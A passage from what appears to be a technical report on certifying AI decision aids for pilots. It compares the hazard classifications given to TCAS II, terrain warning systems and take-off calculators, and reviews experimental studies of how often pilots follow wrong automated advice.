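A time limit for correcting misleading information also applies to decision aids, but it must be based on the decision, not the sensor. At 100 metres a second, an aircraft in a valley covers 620 metres during WAAS's 6.2-second time to alert, so a correction from the turn adviser may come too late. An aid that recommends an airport can take much longer to correct itself, provided the aircraft still has the fuel to reach the alternative.

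Misleading advice is harder to detect than a faulty instrument reading. Two working altimeters should agree, so if they disagree, the crew knows that one of them has failed. The crew can't infer the same from a disagreement between two advisers, because competent advisers may disagree without either having failed. An aid is also most valuable when it recommends something the pilot would not have chosen, so the pilot can't treat a surprising recommendation as a sign of error.

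The size of the error is the hardest criterion to apply, because a recommendation, unlike a position, often has no true value. Suppose an airline passenger has a heart attack. Airport A is 40 minutes away and has a 20 per cent chance of fog. Airport B is 55 minutes away and clear. Both have long enough runways and forecasts that permit a landing, and the aid recommends A. Every fact it shows is correct, but many captains would choose B, while others would accept the risk of fog to save 15 minutes. The recommendation may be poor, but there is no correct answer to measure it against. The same difficulty arises with a combat aid that recommends which of two threats to avoid first, where the opponent may also react to the choice.

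Even the FAA's procedures row does not solve this problem. An assessor can check a displayed procedure against the approved text in the manual, but there is no approved text for advice that an aid generates for each situation.

Terrain warning systems offer a partial precedent for poor output from working equipment. The FAA distinguishes false alerts from nuisance alerts. A false alert comes from a failure or sounds when the conditions for an alert have not been met. A nuisance alert is an inappropriate alert that occurs during normal safe flying because of a design limitation, even though the equipment is working as designed. The recommendation of airport A could be the same kind of event, except that crews find nuisance alerts annoying and may not notice a poor recommendation.

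A hazard assessment is based on failure conditions, which can result from errors as well as failures. An assessor can therefore include bad advice caused by a mistake in the requirements. It is less clear whether the FAA's definition covers a weakness that the developer knew about and accepted as a design limit. If it does not, the aid's most common kind of bad advice could be missing from the worksheet.

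### Candidate definitions of wrong advice

Checking advice against the aid's requirements can show that some advice is wrong, but not all of it. The test suits ordinary software and would catch a bug that swaps left and right in the turn adviser. It would pass any advice that follows a bad requirement, and it works poorly for a learned model, because developers cannot write down the right output for every situation.

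Another definition would count advice as misleading only if it relied on a false fact, such as an old weather report or a wrong hill height. Investigators can check facts, and this definition would cover the errors in source data that the terrain standard left out. But it would exclude the swapped arrow, where the aid had the terrain right and reported the turn wrongly, and the choice of airport A, where the aid had every fact right but may have weighed them badly.

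A third possibility is to set limits that no recommendation may break, such as a minimum clearance from terrain or a minimum fuel reserve on landing. This is closest to the satellite definition, because engineers can measure a breach, set a time for the alert and build an independent monitor. It works well for the turn adviser, but it treats every option within the limits as equally good, so airport A would pass. In an emergency, every available option may break a limit, and the aid would then count as wrong whatever it recommended.

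An assessor could use excess risk to compare options within the limits. Let R(a) be the probability of an accident if the pilot takes action a, given what the aid could have known at the time. The excess risk of a recommendation is R(recommended action) minus R(safest available action), and the advice counts as misleading if this difference exceeds a set limit and no warning arrives in time. Suppose the aid recommends A over B once every 1,000 flight hours, crews always follow the advice, and each time this adds one chance in 100,000 of an accident. The added risk would be 10^-8 per flight hour, ten times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition, even though pilots and investigators would be unlikely to call any one of these recommendations wrong.

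That comparison is somewhat unfair to the aid, because crews without one would sometimes choose A too, and because the limits are meant for failures, not judgement. The definition also depends on estimates of R, which may come from a model with the same blind spots as the aid. And it counts only accidents, so someone must still decide how much extra risk to the whole aircraft is acceptable for the sake of one passenger.

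A panel of experienced pilots could make that judgement instead, given the same information as the aid. Panels can weigh things that a formula leaves out, but if seven pilots out of ten prefer B, it isn't obvious whether the aid was wrong. A panel would also mark down an aid that found a better option than the experts did. Judging by results is worse still, because airport A would be free of fog four times in five, so the same recommendation would count as right on most days and wrong on the others.

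Another approach, drawn from WAAS, is to judge the aid's stated confidence. Suppose the aid gives each airport it recommends a 95 per cent chance of staying open. In 1,000 such recommendations, about 50 of the airports should close. If 200 do, the aid has been giving false assurance, even if nobody can say which recommendations were wrong. This test needs many comparable cases, which are rare in combat, and a good average may hide poor performance in winter or at unfamiliar airports. The aid's confidence score is also a weak safeguard in flight, because the model is rating its own advice. For primary flight information, the FAA advises that a processor should not be the one to flag its own wrong values.

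For an aid like the turn adviser, fixed limits and a check on the underlying facts would cover most of the dangerous cases, and engineers could test both. For diversion or tactical advice, those two tests are only a minimum, and the remaining cases would have to be judged by excess risk or confidence.

The missing definition is a bigger problem for estimating probability than for assigning a severity class. An assessor can classify "pilot follows a recommendation that leads into high ground" as catastrophic without a general definition of a bad recommendation. But to show that this happens less than once in a billion flight hours, the developer must be able to count bad recommendations, which requires defining them first.

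## How were earlier advisory systems classified?

Aviation authorities have already classified several systems that advise pilots but don't control the aircraft. They did so without a general definition of bad advice. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Terrain warning systems tell them to pull up. Electronic flight bags calculate figures such as take-off speeds. The authorities rate wrong output from TCAS II as hazardous, from most terrain warning systems as major, and from electronic flight bags as minor at most.

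For collision avoidance and terrain warning, the hazard class appears in a technical standard order (ETSO in EASA's versions), which sets the minimum standard for one type of equipment. Manufacturers often develop such equipment before they know which aircraft will carry it. Under EASA's *Certification Specifications for European Technical Standard Orders (CS-ETSO)* (2025), they then assume a hazard class for the intended installation. This class should be at least as high as any minimum in the order.

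### Collision avoidance

TCAS II queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and uses the replies to predict how close each aircraft will come. The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Systems (TCAS II)* (2017) describes two kinds of message. A traffic advisory appears 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach and helps the crew look for the other aircraft. A resolution advisory (RA) may follow, 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. It gives the pilot a vertical manoeuvre to fly, such as "climb", and the display shows how steeply to fly it. If both aircraft have TCAS II, the units coordinate so that one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend".

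A resolution advisory (RA) is officially only advice, but in practice the pilot has little discretion. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011) defines a collision avoidance system as one that provides "advice", and the FAA says that TCAS II does not diminish the pilot's authority. Yet the FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) tells crews to follow an RA even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. If the RA changes to a stronger or opposite manoeuvre, they have 2.5 seconds to respond. Only stall, windshear and terrain warnings take priority. A crew that can see the other aircraft may disregard the RA only if it has no doubt that this aircraft caused the alert and that the two will not collide. The agency's earlier guidance, *Air Carrier Operational Approval and Use of TCAS II* (2013), said that "in no case" should a pilot manoeuvre opposite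 to an RA.

Following a TCAS resolution advisory (RA) over a controller's instruction became the rule after a collision in 2002. On 1 July, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS told the same crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's pilots obeyed the controller and the Boeing's pilots obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. German investigators found that the international rules for using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization then amended its procedures so that an RA takes precedence over the controller's instructions.

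This rule undermines the usual case for crew credit, which is that the pilot's freedom to reject advice is a safeguard. A pilot who rejects good advice from TCAS II can cause a collision, because the other crew is manoeuvring on the assumption that both will comply. The FAA also says that crews may be unable to judge in real time whether an RA is responding to a valid threat. Since the guidance tells pilots not to try, an assessor can hardly assume that they will detect a wrong RA.

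### One class for every failure, then two

EASA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) Airborne Equipment, TCAS II* (ETSO-C119c, 2009) classified any failure of the function as hazardous. It did not distinguish between a wrong resolution advisory (RA) and a unit that had switched itself off and notified the crew.

The avionics maker Garmin objected to the draft, according to EASA's *Comment Response Document (CRD) to Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2009-03* (2009). Garmin argued that a failure's severity depends on the whole aircraft, where other equipment may reduce the effect, so a fixed class for a single piece of equipment made no sense. It asked EASA to delete the paragraph or allow for such mitigation. EASA replied that the argument might hold for other systems, but that TCAS involves two aircraft, and it did not expect extra protection on one of them to justify a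 lower class.

EASA's answer is good for wrong advice, since a Boeing crew can do little about what the Tupolev's display shows. It is weaker for a loss of function that the crew knows about, because they can then tell the controller and keep a better lookout. The later ETSO-C119e classifies misleading information as hazardous and loss of function as minor.

A third possibility is that the unit stops working and nobody notices. This happened over Brazil in 2006, when an Embraer business jet collided head-on with a Boeing 737. *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023), a presentation to an FAA workshop, recounts that the Embraer's pilots did not realise their transponder and TCAS were off. Neither crew received an advisory, and everyone on the 737 died. The American standard for TCAS II listed only one failure condition, loss of function, and did not mention an RA that fails to appear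 when it should.

Section 2.3.8 of the FAA's 2017 airworthiness circular covers "missing" resolution advisories (RAs), which come late or not at all when a threat is present. It classifies software that gives an incorrect RA or causes a missing one as a hazardous failure condition and requires level B development. The FAA's standard for ACAS Xa, the successor to TCAS II, also rates incorrect and missing RAs as hazardous, and it rates false RAs as major. It is therefore safest to read the minor rating for loss in ETSO-C119e as applying only to loss that the crew knows about.

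Maggard reports that applicants, and even some of the FAA's own certification offices, have wrongly classified unannounced loss of TCAS II as minor or as having no safety effect, and that such cases still occur. They presumably reasoned that controllers keep aircraft apart, pilots look out of the window, and TCAS is only a backup.

Because of these protections, the FAA permits a higher failure rate, but it does not change the severity class. It allows an RA to be missing without any failure indication at a rate of 10^-4 per flight hour near airports and 10^-5 en route, which is 1,000 and 100 times looser than the usual limit for a hazardous failure condition. Applicants may assume that a potential threat appears once every 10 hours near airports and once every 200 hours en route. Together, these figures would allow a unit to be out of service without any indication for about one hour in 1,000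 near airports, or one in 500 en route.

This method could suit other decision aids. Software has a development level but no failure rate, so relaxing the allowed failure rate makes the hardware cheaper and leaves the software at level B. If an assessor instead used the same protections to lower the severity to minor, the software would drop to level D. Undeserved crew credit therefore does much less damage when it is applied to the probability than when it is applied to the severity.

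TCAS II also partly solves the problem of defining wrong advice. Two units can coordinate only if they use the same logic, so the authorities publish the collision avoidance logic in full, down to pseudocode, and manufacturers implement it. Testers can compare any RA with the one this logic would give. The comparison shows only whether a unit follows the logic. The logic itself may be poor, and it has been revised several times to correct shortcomings. An aid that generates tactical advice usually has no such published reference.

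### Terrain warning

Before 1975 the world's airline jets had about eight accidents a year in which crews flew a working aircraft into the ground, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria for the Installation Approval of a Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000). The first ground proximity warnings greatly reduced this number. Modern terrain awareness and warning systems (TAWS) also compare the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map, so they can warn about a mountain ahead as well as the ground below.

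TAWS equipment comes in three classes. Class A, which airliners carry, includes a terrain display and the widest set of warnings. Class B has fewer warnings and needs no display. Class C is for smaller aeroplanes whose owners install it voluntarily. The FAA's current standard, from 2017, gives these hazard classes:

| Failure of the TAWS computer | Class A and B | Class C |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading information | Major | Minor |
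| False terrain warning | Major | Minor |
| Unannounced loss | Major | Minor |
| Loss of function | Minor | Minor |

The lower rating for Class C is hard to explain by effect alone, because hitting a mountain is no less dangerous in a small aeroplane. The classification paragraph of the 2012 standard did not separate the equipment classes. The FAA does not give a reason for the split, but cost is a plausible one. Nobody has to buy Class C equipment, and a major classification would raise the software from level D to level C, which takes much more work. If the extra cost persuaded owners to fly without any terrain warning, the stricter classification could lead to more crashes. This is a reasonable policy argument, but it concerns the benefit of having the equipment, not the severity of its failure.

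The authorities also limit which errors count. The American definition of hazardously misleading information left out errors in source data. An earlier European standard in EASA's *Decision N° 2007/017/R of the Executive Director* (2007) went further by letting manufacturers disregard false inputs, such as wrong altitude, terrain or airport data, when they show that the computer meets its classification.

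Other rules deal with some of these inputs. The FAA requires a suitable position source and expects functions that depend on it to switch off, and the crew to be notified, when the position becomes too inaccurate. Manufacturers need a procedure for telling operators about new terrain data, and the maintenance instructions should explain how to check that the database covers the intended region. Dividing the work this way is sensible if someone is responsible for each part. But when a decision aid combines data from many sources, an assessor who excludes bad inputs from the assessment may leave out most of the ways its advice can go wrong.

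The intended use of the terrain display also supports its classification. The FAA calls the display a strategic planning tool, which helps pilots notice and correct a bad flight path before any alert occurs. Pilots are not supposed to navigate by it tactically during an alert, when they carry out the escape procedure first and look at the map afterwards. The turn adviser in the valley picks a direction when the ground is already close, which is the kind of use this restriction rules out. Its developer therefore could not justify reusing the major classification from TAWS just by showing that both systems use a terrain map.

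As with TCAS II, the FAA was lenient about TAWS failure rates. In its 2000 guidance, it asked for a rate of no more than 10^-5 for misleading information from the TAWS computer itself, the usual limit for a major failure condition, but accepted 10^-4 per flight hour for the installed system.

### Electronic flight bags and take-off figures

For electronic flight bags, the authorities set a maximum hazard class and admit only the functions that fit under it, rather than finding a class for each function. The FAA's advisory circular AC 120-76D (2017) covers Type A applications, whose failure has no safety effect, and Type B applications, whose failure is classed as minor at most. EASA's operating rules use the same two types but refer to "malfunction or misuse" rather than failure alone. They also prohibit Type B applications from replacing or duplicating any system that the regulations require.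 The operator evaluates these applications, which do not go through the certification process that TCAS software does.

Document viewers fit easily under this limit. Take-off performance calculators are also Type B but much closer to a decision aid. The crew enters the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather, and the application calculates the engine thrust to set and the speeds at which to raise the nose and climb away. Two events show what can happen when those figures are wrong.

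On 14 October 2004, MK Airlines flight 1602, a Boeing 747 freighter, ran off the end of the runway while trying to take off from Halifax. It hit an earth bank and broke up, killing all seven people on board. Canada's Transportation Safety Board concluded that the crew had probably used a laptop to calculate the take-off thrust and speeds with the weight from the previous departure, about 240 tonnes. The aircraft weighed about 353 tonnes, so the thrust and speeds were far too low. The investigators thought the crew had most likely not done the independent check that company procedures required.

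On 20 March 2009 the crew of Emirates flight 407, an Airbus A340 leaving Melbourne with 275 people on board, entered a take-off weight of 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9. The tail struck the runway, and the aircraft ran past the end and hit airport equipment before it climbed away and later landed safely. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the mistake had passed through several checks, and that neither take-off standards nor crew training gave pilots a way to recognise that the aircraft was accelerating too slowly.

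In both events the laptops gave suitable figures for the weights they had, and software developed to level A would have given the same ones. A crew had made almost the same mistake without a laptop in 2003, when a Singapore Airlines 747 scraped its tail at Auckland after someone wrote a weight 100 tonnes too low on a paper card. Defenders of the minor classification can fairly say that these errors occur in a task that predates laptops, and that a computer at least removes the arithmetic mistakes.

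The line between crew error and software error is less clear in the MK Airlines case. The investigators described a feature of the laptop program that could replace a newly entered weight with the stored one when users viewed another page, without alerting them. If that happened at Halifax, the program helped produce the wrong figures while working as designed, and an assessor who looked only for malfunctions would miss its role.

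The accidents are therefore weak evidence of how often performance software fails, but strong evidence of how severe the effects can be. The aircraft responds to the thrust and speeds that the pilots use, whether a typing mistake or a software bug produced them. When pilots believe figures that are badly wrong in the unsafe direction, the result can be catastrophic. A calculator that gives the crew too low a thrust setting can lead to the same overrun as the misleading engine indications that the FAA rates as catastrophic, yet the calculator's failure is classified as minor.

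The difference must come from the checks that crews make before departure. Under EASA's guidance, both pilots calculate the figures independently, formally compare the results and look for gross errors. The comparison works well against typing mistakes, since two people seldom mistype a weight in the same way. It is less useful against a software fault, because two tablets running the same program will give the same wrong answer, and it cannot catch a wrong weight that both pilots copy from the load sheet. In those cases the crew would depend on the gross-error check, so the soundness of the minor classification depends on how reliable that check is.

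### Why the classes differ

Part of the difference comes from how closely pilots are expected to follow the output. The clearest evidence comes from TCAS I, which shows nearby traffic but does not recommend a manoeuvre. EASA's *ETSO-C118a* (2018) rates hazardously misleading information from TCAS I as major, one class below TCAS II. Under the FAA's earlier guidance, airline crews were not to leave their assigned path on the basis of a traffic advisory alone, whereas a resolution advisory (RA) calls for an immediate manoeuvre. The comparison is imperfect because American rules allow TCAS I mainly on smaller aircraft, but both systems warn of the same danger.

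Compliance cannot be the whole explanation, though. TAWS has the lower class, even though pilots are supposed to obey a terrain warning as promptly as an RA and the terrain warning takes priority if both sound. One reason may be that a false "pull up" sends the aircraft upwards, where there is usually room, while a wrong RA can send it into the path of the other aircraft. The authorities rate false alerts as major for both systems, which fits this explanation. It does not account for missing alerts, which are rated hazardous for TCAS II and major for TAWS, even though a missing alert from either system can end in a crash that kills everyone on board. That difference may exist because a mid-air collision involves a second aircraft, which EASA emphasised in its reply to Garmin.

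The time available determines whether a crew can check the output. A crew at the gate has minutes to repeat a take-off calculation, while a crew responding to an RA has seconds. The available time can be misleading, as on the Emirates flight, where the crew had plenty of time to find the mistake while nothing seemed wrong but very little once the aircraft was running out of runway.

Independent checks influence the classes most, but the authorities treat them inconsistently. They accept a cross-check between pilots as grounds for keeping take-off calculators at minor. For TCAS II, Maggard says lookout and air traffic control do not justify lowering the severity to minor. There is a good argument for the stricter treatment. A resolution advisory usually matters only when the controller and the pilots have already failed to keep the aircraft apart, so an assessor who relies on them again counts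 the same protection twice. The same reasoning applies to any aid that pilots consult because they are still unsure after checking their other sources.

Systems that the rules require also tend to have higher hazard classes. American rules require TCAS II on turbine aeroplanes above 33,000 pounds, and FlightGlobal reports that European rules require it or ACAS Xa on aircraft that weigh more than 5.7 tonnes or may carry more than 19 passengers. Rules also require Class A and B terrain warning on many aircraft, but they don't require Class C or electronic flight bags. Much of this pattern probably arises because regulators tend to require equipment that prevents deadly accidents. Requiring equipment doesn't directly make its failure more severe, but it may do so indirectly, because crews train with mandatory equipment and procedures come to depend on it.

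An advisory label has not guaranteed a low hazard class. TCAS II cannot move the aircraft and its pilots keep their full authority, yet wrong advice from it is still classified as hazardous. These precedents do not show that every decision aid deserves a high class. TCAS I has a lower class than TCAS II, a loss that the crew knows about is minor for all three kinds of equipment, and nobody has shown that a document viewer needs level B software. Existing classes may also be a poor guide for a new aid, since the minor rating for take-off calculators depends on checks that have failed in service. An assessor who cites one of these systems as a precedent needs to show that the new aid resembles it in the ways listed below.

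| | TCAS II | TAWS | Take-off calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Vertical manoeuvre | Warning to pull up; terrain display on Class A | Thrust and speeds |
| Class if misleading | Hazardous | Major (A and B); minor (C) | Minor at most |
| Class if lost, with notice | Minor | Minor | Minor at most |
| Expected response | Follow at once, even against a controller | Follow warnings at once; use the display for planning | Use the figures after cross-checking |
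| Time to act or check | Seconds | Seconds after a warning | Minutes at the gate, seconds on the runway |
| Independent checks | Lookout and controllers, which may already have failed | Charts, altimeters and the view outside | Second calculation and gross-error check |
| Carriage | Required on larger aircraft | Required for A and B on many aircraft; voluntary for C | Voluntary |

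## How often do pilots follow wrong advice?

Assessors who grant crew credit assume that pilots will catch an aid's mistakes. Researchers have tested this assumption since the 1990s by giving pilots decision aids designed to sometimes give wrong advice. Across these studies, the share of pilots who followed the wrong advice ranged from three in eight to all, but the groups were small and the tasks varied too widely for an average to mean much.

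Psychologists divide automation bias into two errors. A commission error is acting on wrong advice without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid gave no warning of it. A pilot who follows the turn adviser's arrow into a hillside makes a commission error, while one who keeps flying straight because the display is blank makes an omission error. An assessor needs figures for both, because commission errors are relevant to the worksheet row for misleading information and omission errors to the row for unannounced loss.

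### The first experiments

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft, whose instruments appear on screens, in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. One message announced an engine fire while the other engine indications stayed normal. The pilots who received it shut the engine down anyway, and many later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared.

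The researchers also made some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but this finding came from a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The finding therefore gives little support to the idea that a rule making pilots responsible for the decision will make them verify the advice.

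To find out how many errors an aid causes, researchers need to compare its users with people who do the same job without it. Skitka made this comparison in *Automation*, a report to NASA, with 80 students, not pilots. They used a joystick to keep a symbol inside a moving circle, pressed a button as they passed points on a map, and watched a set of gauges. Half had an aid that told them when to respond. In 100 events, the aid missed a needed prompt six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

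| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| 12 events on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.6 (47%) | 11.8 (99%) |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid raised the overall score but also led to errors that hardly anyone made without it. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. They underestimated the aid's accuracy, which they put at about 82 per cent when it was 94 per cent. Errors were most common among students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map.

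On these figures, the aid would stop being useful once it was wrong on about one event in five, if people kept responding to it in the same way and every mistake were equally serious. Mistakes in a cockpit are rarely equally serious. An aid that prevents many small slips but causes one crash may improve a pilot's average score, and the hazard assessment still has to classify the crash.

Skitka's second experiment tested safeguards that operators might rely on for crew credit. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and the second crew member in each pair also had arithmetic problems to solve, much as a co-pilot has other work. Adding a second crew member did not affect commission or omission errors, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction or telling students in training that they must verify. Only teaching students about automation bias itself helped. It cut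 commission errors to 2.6 out of six, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but did not reduce omission errors. Skitka says a parallel simulator study with pilots also found that automation bias persisted in two-person crews.

The form of the aid's output matters too. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail can call for nearly opposite recoveries, so a pilot who misjudges the ice's location may make things worse. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display, which describes the problem, and nine had a command display, which tells the pilot what to do. Accurate information from either display improved the pilots' handling of the ice. When the information was wrong, both groups did worse than the pilots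 with no aid, especially the group with command displays. The turn adviser's arrow is a command display, so this evidence suggests that its errors would do more harm than those of a status display.

### Airline pilots choosing where to divert

A more recent experiment concerns diversions, in which a flight cannot reach its destination and the crew must choose another airport. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, recruited 32 professional pilots from four German airlines, with a median of 2,500 flight hours. Each sat alone at a desktop simulator of an Airbus A320, beside a tablet that listed nearby airports with their runways, weather, distance and the fuel remaining on arrival. Eight pilots used each of four variants:

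- The baseline showed the table of airports once an emergency began, with no AI.
- The recommendations variant also ranked the airports and marked up to three as the best.
- Continuous support displayed the table throughout the flight and highlighted possible problems in yellow and red, but never recommended an airport.
- The combined variant gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

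The "AI" was a formula the researchers had tuned by hand. As with a learned model, a pilot could not easily tell why it ranked one airport above another, because it weighed so many criteria.

In the scenario that tested overreliance, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing, and the aid recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. Pilots of other flights bound for Hamburg would want to land there too, and when something similar happened in reality, Hanover filled up. The aid had no data on traffic, and all the pilots had heard beforehand that it used only the information shown in the table. The researchers counted pilots as overreliant if they chose Hanover without considering the traffic. They did not count those who considered it but still expected to get in, or those who said they would ask a controller. Pilots in these two groups learned that Hanover was running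 out of room.

| Variant | Overreliant pilots | 95% interval for the true rate | Risk relative to baseline (95% interval) | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | 2–47% | – | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 41–93% | 6 (0.92–39.18) | 0.02 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 22–78% | 4 (0.56–28.40) | 0.14 |
| Combined | 3 of 8 | 14–69% | 3 (0.39–23.07) | 0.28 |

The last column gives the probability, from Fisher's exact test, of a difference at least this large if the variant had no effect. The tests were one-sided, so they counted only differences in the direction the researchers expected. Only the recommendations variant had a probability below the usual threshold of 0.05.

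### What groups of eight can show

With one overreliant pilot in the baseline group, another group needed at least six for the difference to be statistically significant. Five would have given a p-value of 0.06, so the finding depends on a single pilot. The one-sided p-value is 0.02 and the two-sided value is 0.04, but a simple correction for the researchers' three comparisons raises the one-sided value to 0.06. The confidence interval for the relative risk also just includes 1, which would mean no effect, although the approximate formula used to calculate it works poorly for groups this small.

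The result is therefore reasonable evidence that recommendations made these pilots more likely to overlook the traffic, but it is a poor guide to how much more likely. It also can't show that the other AI variants were safe, because three or four overreliant pilots out of eight is compatible with either a large effect or none. Zhang and Reicherts (2025) later wrote in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* that continuous support led to less overreliance than recommendations, but a difference between six and four pilots out of eight would arise by chance about 30 per cent of the time.

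Counting airport choices may also exaggerate the effect, because some pilots avoided Hanover without thinking about traffic, for example because Berlin was closer. Five of the eight baseline pilots gave traffic as a reason, as did five with the combined variant, three with continuous support and two with recommendations. On this measure, the gap between the baseline and recommendations shrinks from five pilots to three.

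Company policy is another possible explanation. Pilots who asked what their airline wanted learned that it preferred Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf, so they had a reason unrelated to the AI to find Hanover acceptable. However, the eight baseline pilots could ask the same question, and seven of them went to Berlin.

The pilots with continuous support never saw a recommendation, but half of them still overlooked the traffic. The highlights may have contributed. Berlin's runway was slightly wet, so the tablet marked it in red. Baseline pilots dismissed the wet runway in a few words or didn't mention it, whereas many pilots with highlights found the red hard to ignore even though they judged the runway safe. An assessor who examines only a decision aid's explicit recommendations would miss this kind of influence.

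A second scenario shows that an acceptance rate alone can mislead. A passenger had a heart attack on a flight between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the aid recommended Casablanca. The researchers expected resistance because four pilots they had consulted beforehand preferred Faro or a return to Tenerife. All 16 pilots who saw the recommendation chose Casablanca, but so did 15 of the 16 who saw none, mainly because it was about ten minutes closer. The aid therefore made almost no difference, despite the 100 per cent acceptance rate.

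### Language models and assistants in the cockpit

*A Pilot Study* (Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, 2025), an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested pilots with a language model whose errors were unscripted. In a consumer flight simulator, 23 pilots, most of them private pilots, flew a small propeller aircraft from Telluride, a mountain airport, at maximum weight and in extreme heat. One group could question Claude 3 Opus, a language model from early 2024 that could look things up in the aircraft's manuals. The other had LISA, an aid that compares the state of the aircraft with past accident reports and advises the pilot without being asked.

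In the first scenario the engine was losing power, and the pilot's only sign of this was a slightly low reading on one gauge. The right response was to abandon the take-off. Every pilot with the language model took off and crashed, while 80 per cent of those with LISA avoided the accident. The language model answered questions but did not monitor the engine, so it could not warn a pilot who had not asked.

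The second scenario required the pilot to take off with the flaps up, contrary to the practice in most training aircraft. Two of the 11 pilots in the language-model group asked about flaps. The model wrongly recommended the usual practice for this aircraft, and both pilots followed the advice and crashed.

Both pilots who consulted the model accepted its wrong answer, but two is too few to generalise from. The answer also agreed with what most of the pilots already believed. Both users crashed, as did five of the nine pilots who did not consult the model. If the advice had made no difference, there would still have been about a 38 per cent chance that both users were among the seven who crashed. Arnold and colleagues say the advice settled one pilot's doubts, which is a plausible way for bad advice to do harm, but the experiment can't show whether the two pilots would have survived without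 it. No group flew without any aid. Later language models would probably make this mistake less often, but that would not show that pilots had become better at spotting wrong answers.

Assessors can learn less about wrong advice from other recent cockpit studies with real pilots, because those studies tested something else. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) describes language-model guidance that adapts to a pilot's mental workload. Eight pilots tried it in virtual reality while preparing an aircraft for flight, and the study provides initial evidence that it helped them manage their workload.

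Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for 'Intelligent Assistant' Systems in Future Flight Deck Design*, had four professional pilots work with a simulated assistant in a scenario where an engine's oil overheated and the second pilot was incapacitated. The assistant carried out the shutdown checklist itself, counting down before each action so that the pilot could stop it. Because it acts unless the pilot objects, it is not a decision aid in the sense used here. The pilots disliked its spoken narration, which could drown out other important sounds. The researchers left its effect on reliance to further work.

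There is little published evidence on military pilots. The interviews for *AdaptiveCoPilot* included fighter and Black Hawk helicopter pilots, but interviews cannot show how often such pilots would follow a wrong instruction in combat. In the closest military experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), 236 army cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took a survey in which they identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets showed less automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education.

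Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. Fewer than half of the invited cadets volunteered, and those who did answered a questionnaire that took a median of 12 minutes. A combat pilot has to judge advice while flying under threat, so the result is a reason to test military pilots separately rather than assume they are less prone to the error.

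### Good advice that people reject

Pilots can also rely on an aid too little. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to reject a computer's advice in favour of one's own judgement. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

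Assessors can't assume that pilots will always follow an aid's advice. In the Telluride experiment, nine of the 11 pilots with the language model stopped using it after the first scenario, apparently out of frustration. One new pilot deliberately ignored LISA's advice, then blamed it for not preventing the accidents. Some of the airline pilots in the diversion study set the recommendations aside at first and worked out an answer themselves.

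Aids also often improve decisions on average, as LISA and the accurate icing displays did. *Human-machine collaboration in destabilised approaches* (Beller, Bjurling and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that warns airline pilots when an approach is likely to become unstable, meaning too fast, off its path or with the aircraft not ready to land. In the simulator, it made pilots more likely to break off an unstable approach when they should. It was less successful at helping them stabilise fast approaches when that was still possible.

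Another objection is that the experiments themselves cause overreliance. Zhang and colleagues observe that most studies of AI-assisted decisions use simple artificial tasks and participants with no expertise. People who repeat a dull task for an hour, with nothing at stake, may accept the computer's answer just to finish. Zhang and Reicherts report an experiment in which participants used an AI aid only in short sessions spread over a longer period, and overreliance still increased over time. Long sessions therefore do not fully explain the overreliance, though volunteers still differ from working pilots in other ways.

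Experiments can also make people look more careful than they would be in service, because the aids tested usually make far more errors than an approved aid would. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Skitka's aid failed on 12 events in about an hour, so the laboratory figures may well be too low for an aid as reliable as the turn adviser.

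### What makes acceptance go up or down

A long run of correct answers with no visible errors makes checking an aid seem pointless, while obvious or irritating failures can make people abandon it, as the Telluride pilots did.

Zhang and Reicherts describe two studies in which people relied on AI appropriately in easy decisions but were much more overreliant in hard ones, because someone who has no idea of the answer has little basis for challenging the computer. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites several other studies with the same result. This weakens the case for crew credit in the hard decisions that aids are meant to support.

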